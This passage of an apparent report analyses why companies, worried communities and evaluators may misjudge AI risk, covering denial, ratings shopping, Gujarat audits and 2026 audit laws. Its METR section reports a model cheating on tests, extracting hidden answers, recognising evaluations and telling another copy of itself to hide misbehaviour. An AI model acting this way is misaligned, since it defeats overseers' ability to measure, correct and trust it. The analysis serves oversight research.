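Here x is the share of colleagues in denial, d is the dread the person would feel if none of them were, and h is the extra harm if all of them are. The variable s measures how much expected harm weighs on the person now, and k is what the person loses by being in denial, including through their own bad decisions.

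Suppose s is 1, d is 2, h is 6 and k is 5. When nobody else is in denial, facing the news causes 2 units of dread, which is less than the cost of denial, so everyone stays realistic. The dread rises to 8 units when everybody else is in denial, which is more than the cost of denial, so the last realist goes into denial too. The tipping point comes when half the group is in denial. Two laboratories with the same evidence and equally honest staff could therefore end up with opposite views of a risk, depending on what share of each laboratory's staff was in denial at the start.

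If colleagues' denial helps others, h is negative. For example, researchers may be too optimistic about a difficult defense against AI misuse, but their work on it still does everyone some good. As more of them become too optimistic, the future looks less bad to the rest, who then find it easier to be realistic.

The condition fits a global catastrophe unusually well. An employee who thinks her company will go bankrupt can sell her shares and find another job, which removes much of the dread. Changing employers would not protect her from a catastrophe that affects everyone, and denial at other laboratories adds to the harm she expects. The model also suggests that people would be less prone to denial if they could do something useful with bad news. An engineer with the power to stop a release has much less reason to ignore a failed test, because she can prevent the harm by acting on it.

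Bénabou (2013) argues that realism and denial both spread from the top down in a hierarchy, because leaders' decisions affect their staff far more than staff decisions affect leaders. This makes a chief executive's beliefs especially important.

### Are AI companies in denial?

People's interests can distort their judgment even when they all have the same information. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with colleagues, gave students the documents from a real lawsuit and asked them to predict what the judge had awarded. Students playing the injured party predicted much higher awards than students playing the defendant. The gap was smaller among students who learned their side only after reading the documents, so the bias apparently came partly from how students read them.

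The leaders of AI companies have far more at stake. The Korea Times reports that Dario Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. This stake gives them a strong incentive to believe the company does more good than harm.

Amodei and Altman have both warned publicly about losing control of AI, and both have called for slower progress. Leaders who acknowledge the danger could still hold a self-serving belief that the technology is safer in their own hands than in a rival's. This belief would allow a developer to take the danger seriously and keep building. One developer could be right about this, but they could hardly all be right.

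Differences between groups of experts give little support to the idea that people who work on AI simply deny its risks. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a higher probability of extinction than superforecasters did. If working on AI made people play down its dangers, the experts' estimate should have been lower. But AI experts include academics and safety researchers as well as company staff, and people who work in AI safety have a career interest in the risk being large.

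Comparing industry staff with other experts would address the question more directly, but the result would be hard to interpret. Lower risk estimates among staff could be self-serving or could come from inside knowledge of how well safeguards work. People who are very worried about AI may also refuse to work for a developer, which would lower the staff average even if the job changed nobody's mind.

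Following the same people over time, as the LEAP panel could, would avoid most of these problems. If researchers' risk estimates fall after they join a developer and rise again after they leave, self-interest becomes a more likely explanation, although they also gain and lose access to private evidence. If employees who sell most of their shares after Anthropic's listing become more worried than otherwise similar colleagues who keep theirs, inside knowledge can't easily explain the difference. But employees who were already becoming worried might be more likely to sell.

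### Communities that expect catastrophe

Herding can raise estimates of AI risk as well as lower them. Many people who worry about AI read the same authors and attend the same meetings, including those of the effective altruism movement.

A probability that many respected people repeat can seem much better supported than it is. Suppose someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent talks to five people who are alarmed, and believes each would be three times as likely to be alarmed if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not. If the five reached their views independently, the listener's estimate should rise to about 71 percent. If all five were persuaded by the same essay, they count as one piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise only to about 3 percent.

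Reputation may matter more for forecasts of catastrophe than for forecasts of profit. A fund manager eventually gets a record of gains and losses, but someone who gives a 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100 cannot, so other people judge the forecast mainly by whether it sounds reasonable to them. In a community where most people are worried, a researcher who concludes that the risk is tiny may lose friends, funding or a job. A researcher in a skeptical university department may face similar losses for the opposite conclusion.

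Something like bubble riding is also possible. The head of a charity could privately decide that the danger is exaggerated but keep raising money as long as donors are worried.

In Bénabou's model, people deny bad news because expecting it is unpleasant. The model fits communities that expect an AI catastrophe less well, because their belief is not a comforting one. But worry can also bring rewards, including friendship and a sense of doing important work. People who have built their lives around a danger may dislike hearing that it is smaller than they thought.

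Experts and superforecasters in the tournament already disagreed before they discussed their forecasts, so conformity during it did not create the gap, though either group could have picked up its views from friends years earlier. Superforecasters often talk to one another, so their agreement on a low estimate may reflect fewer independent judgments than there were superforecasters.

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, about half of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so those participants were able to accept good news.

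## Why evaluators may misjudge the risks they measure

Few investors, insurers or regulators can test a frontier model themselves, so much of what they know about its dangers comes from evaluators. If an evaluator makes a mistake, everyone who relies on its report may repeat it. Some mistakes come from incentives, since most evaluators depend on developers for money or access. Others would happen even if every evaluator were honest, because the available tests measure dangerous abilities poorly.

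### Who tests frontier models

Developers do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They also give some outsiders access to their models, often before release.

| Evaluator | Who pays | How it gets access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Through their jobs | Developer |
| Commercial contractor | Usually the developer | Contract with the developer | Usually the developer |
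| Nonprofit, such as METR | Mainly donors | Developer's permission | The nonprofit, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Agreement with the developer, sometimes backed by legal powers | The government, within similar limits |

METR says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to test a model before release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone.

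OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". METR had also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such a right can mislead the public even if the developer edits nothing, because readers see the reports the developer approved and may never learn that others existed.

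Governments have more leverage. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* that the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June by placing export controls on them. The government then worked with Anthropic on security before letting it offer the models again. But the White House did not publish the evaluation framework it discussed with developers in August, so outsiders cannot check what a model has to do to pass.

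A government can also have a conflict of interest. President Trump created a task force in October to coordinate federal AI policy and make sure the United States "continues to lead the World", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials with that goal may hesitate to delay an American model.

### Ratings shopping

Economists have studied evaluators' incentives for longer in other markets, such as credit ratings. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the company issuing a bond usually pays for its rating. The company can ask several agencies for ratings and publish the most favorable one, which economists call ratings shopping.

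When issuers shop for the best rating, published ratings are inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agency is right on average, but the best of the three ratings exceeds the bond's true quality by an average of 3 ÷ (2√π), or about 0.85 standard deviations. The last column of the table shows how often an issuer could get a passing grade for a bond whose true quality is one standard deviation below the passing mark.

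| Ratings obtained | Average excess of the best rating | Chance that a bad bond gets at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

A buyer who knew that the issuer had obtained three ratings could subtract 0.85 from the published one, but buyers usually don't know how many ratings the issuer asked for. Shopping also does more harm when quality is hard to judge, because honest raters then disagree more. If their typical error doubles, so does the average excess.

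Rating agencies may also bias their ratings to win business. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions two studies that suggest this. One found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

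An AI developer can make a model look safer by choosing among outside evaluators, or by running a test under several settings and reporting the least alarming result. This has less effect if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if the errors of three tests have a correlation of 0.75, the least alarming result is too favorable by about 0.42 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.85 if the errors are independent.

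### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In a randomized trial, Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether different incentives would make auditors report more honestly. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. In the part of the system the trial covered, each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator.

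The rules already required auditors to hold a certificate, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for filing false reports. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors charging so little were probably skipping some measurements.

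The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. These plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

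The engineering colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants still under the old system. They found that 29 percent of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, less likely to report falsely.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

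Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports under each system, the improvement remained, so it cannot be due to more honest auditors choosing to work under the new system.

The trial tested all the changes together, so it could not show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, an auditor could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be less effective if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them.

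### How far the comparison fits AI

AI developers also choose most of their outside evaluators and decide how much access to give them for each new model. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer. This applies even to a nonprofit that takes no fees, because it can do much less of its work without access.

A second team could return to a Gujarat factory and measure the same chimney, but nobody can make a similar measurement of the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Another evaluator could repeat a fifth of the tests, which would expose invented results. But if the tests are a poor guide to danger, both evaluators will get the same misleading answer.

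Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that might help. Under it, whoever hires an auditor secretly changes what the auditor is supposed to measure, then sees whether the auditor reports the change. For AI, a regulator could have someone train hidden flaws into some models and ask evaluators to find them. An evaluator that caught eight out of ten planted flaws would have a track record, though real flaws could be harder to find.

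Random assignment would also be difficult. Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat trial, whereas few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. These organizations often specialize, so a lottery might send biology experts to test a model's hacking skills.

AI evaluators face more public scrutiny than the Gujarat auditors did. After a developer releases a model, thousands of people can look for problems, and an evaluator that missed an obvious one will be embarrassed. This gives evaluators a reason to be careful, but it does not apply to models that a developer uses only internally.

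The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, and it punished violations surprisingly often. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because plants expected penalties to follow. An accurate warning about an AI model will do less good if nobody has the power or the desire to act on it.

### Three estimates for the same model

Even with better incentives, an evaluator's own results can vary widely, as they did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was estimating the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a human needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

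GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
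| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

An invented example shows how much scoring can matter. Suppose a model tries five very long tasks, solves one honestly, cheats on two and fails two. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 33 percent if the evaluator leaves out the tasks it cheated on, and 60 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above half, so only that method would suggest a time horizon longer than these tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite are 16 hours or longer.

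None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success can overstate how well the model would do when it finds nothing to exploit. The cheating itself is relevant to an evaluator worried about cyberattacks, because attackers can use the same skill of finding unexpected ways into hidden files.

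METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Its earlier range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top was eight times the bottom under the usual method and almost 900 times with the cheating left out.

Evaluators call a test saturated when models do so well on it that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. Harder tests take time to build. Suppose an evaluator wants 20 new tasks that each take an expert 100 hours, and asks three experts to complete each one to check how long it takes. That is 6,000 hours of work, or about three years for one full-time employee, while developers release new models every few months.

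Short evaluations can also miss rare behavior. The UK AI Security Institute's study of unsanctioned actions, described earlier, had 122 test runs. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, there is an 89 percent chance that 122 runs will all miss the behavior. If customers used that model a million times a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

Other errors make models look more dangerous than they are. For example, an evaluator who relied on the written virology test would have overestimated how much AI helped the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial.

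### Models that recognize a test

Factories in Gujarat knew in advance when an auditor would visit, so they could have run their pollution controls only on that day. Similarly, a model that recognized a test could behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR reported "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and found the model reasoning about the evaluation environment.

This doesn't prove the model was hiding anything. Much of its misbehavior was fairly open, which METR found somewhat reassuring. If OpenAI's monitoring detected ordinary cheating, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a consistent effort to gain power. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Penalizing bad intentions in that text may teach a model to leave them out.

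The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR were less comforting, and included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

Passing a safety test can be very weak evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test. Suppose 10 percent of models have dangerous aims, safe models always pass, and the test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If dangerous models usually recognize the test, so that it catches only 10 percent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 percent.

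A skeptic may reasonably object that if bad behavior is a sign of danger and good behavior may be a sign of hidden danger, no test could ever show that a model is safe. Evaluators would need a different kind of evidence to answer this objection. They could check whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in records of its everyday work, or look for signs in its internal workings that it knows it is in a test. METR thinks that evaluators cannot rule out hidden misbehavior with the usual pre-release checks, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

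### Turning a measurement into a verdict

Developers use thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. The most serious level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Critical, covers dangers including AI that could greatly speed up its own improvement. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this level.

METR's time horizon estimates were too uncertain to show whether OpenAI's model was far ahead of its competitors. METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that it was not. This outside judgment may well be correct, but it depended partly on OpenAI's own figures.

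A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out how sure the evaluator is. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is over a threshold, and so reports that it is below. If releasing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the developer should wait unless the chance is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Someone who reads only the verdict can't tell whether the evaluator's estimate was 20 percent or 1 percent.

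Thresholds can also distort measurements. In Gujarat, many false readings were just under the legal limit. A developer that must pay for expensive safeguards if its model exceeds a threshold has a similar reason to prefer tests that put the model slightly below it. Researchers could look for the same clustering in AI results, but there are too few frontier models to show a clear pattern.

One way to reduce both problems is to apply the stricter safeguards whenever an evaluator can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer then has to pay for those safeguards when a measurement is uncertain, which gives it a reason to fund better tests. However, some models will get expensive safeguards they don't need.

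### Evaluators with a reason to sound alarmed

Evaluators may also exaggerate the danger. Their funding and careers, like those of other people who work on AI safety, may depend partly on concern about the risk. A government institute can more easily defend its budget if the risks seem large.

Selecting which results to publicize can overstate risk by the same arithmetic that makes ratings shopping understate it. If an evaluator runs three tests with independent errors and publicizes the most alarming result, it will overstate the danger by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 20 tests, the average overstatement is almost 1.9 standard deviations. Even if the evaluator doesn't single out a result, journalists can have the same effect by reporting the most frightening one from a long and mostly unremarkable document.

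Evaluators also get more blame for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm. If an evaluator approves a model that later causes a disaster, everyone will know about the mistake. If it wrongly calls a safe model dangerous, the developer may add safeguards, and people may credit them when nothing bad happens. A record of false alarms might eventually damage the evaluator's reputation, but this check is weak for rare events. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe will turn out to be harmless 99 times out of 100, so a correct warning about it usually looks like a false alarm.

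Some evidence from 2026 counts against a strong bias of this kind. METR could have drawn attention to the estimate of more than 270 hours, but it called the figure unreliable and concluded that the model was not far ahead of the field. Active Site published its trial result, which made AI look less dangerous than most forecasters had expected. Both organizations had reasons to sound alarmed, but they also had reasons to be careful, since they could lose the trust of scientists and the cooperation of developers if they exaggerated.

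Researchers could look for bias in either direction by copying the study of credit ratings. They would give the same model to an evaluator paid by the developer and to one funded by worried donors, without letting either see the other's work. If the developer-paid evaluators consistently found less danger across many models, at least one group would be biased. To find out which, researchers would need something like the planted flaws described above.

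### Auditing laws and promises in 2026

In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors, and six companies made a voluntary commitment at the White House. Unlike the Gujarat trial, none of these arrangements stops companies from choosing their own auditors.

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | The developer | Enacted in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
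| California auditor registry | The company that wants an audit | Signed in September 2026; registry due by January 2029 |
| California verification organizations | The company that wants an assessment | Voluntary; takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Each company makes its own arrangements | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year.

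The auditor and the developer are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer is not allowed to make payment depend on the result. These rules offer some protection, but they do not cover the auditor's interest in repeat business. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor an average of $3 million in future fees, which is more than the fee for the audit.

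Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan. They don't have to decide how dangerous its models are. The developer sets its own risk thresholds in the plan, so it could pass the audit with lax ones. The audit would still be useful because it could expose a company that promised safety tests and skipped them.

The law gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although a developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer has to publish the auditor's report within 30 days but can first remove trade secrets and details that might endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removes. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, so officials may have trouble checking whether the developer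 removed too much.

From 2029, a California law will require anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits to register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors in Gujarat could also lose their certificates for false reports, but 29 percent of audits there were still false. California will need to investigate complaints actively if it wants a better result.

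Legislators also loosened the bill's conflict-of-interest rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to its summary, the final law bans seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to please it. The law also bars audits by anyone with an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but the state will have to decide which interests that covers.

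The other California law sets up independent verification organizations to assess AI systems, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. A developer that expects a bad assessment can therefore choose not to request one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organization, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step toward a system with more required audits. She said safety audits work best when auditors have a defined standard. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

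Federal plans are less developed. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper cites as a sign that federal audits are under consideration. According to Crowell & Moring, the White House accord for now relies on what Trump called "self-policing". Its signatories promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their safety controls and report to an independent board committee.

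Business Standard explains that the companies will meet to work out standards themselves, since the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. If they adopt strict standards, the audits could still be informative. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force has since met with the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor. The deadline makes it harder for a company to delay the audit indefinitely, but it doesn't make the auditor independent.

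Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company would address a different weakness, evaluators' limited access. People who work there every day could see internal incidents, unreleased models and records of how models behave outside tests. METR thinks evaluators need this access to find out whether a model is hiding its misbehavior.

But evaluators who share an office with the people they judge may become less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful when the plants no longer chose or paid them, so better incentives can overcome at least some bias. Embedded evaluators would be in a similar position if a public body or an industry fund appointed and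 paid them, and if they could publish a warning without the company's approval.
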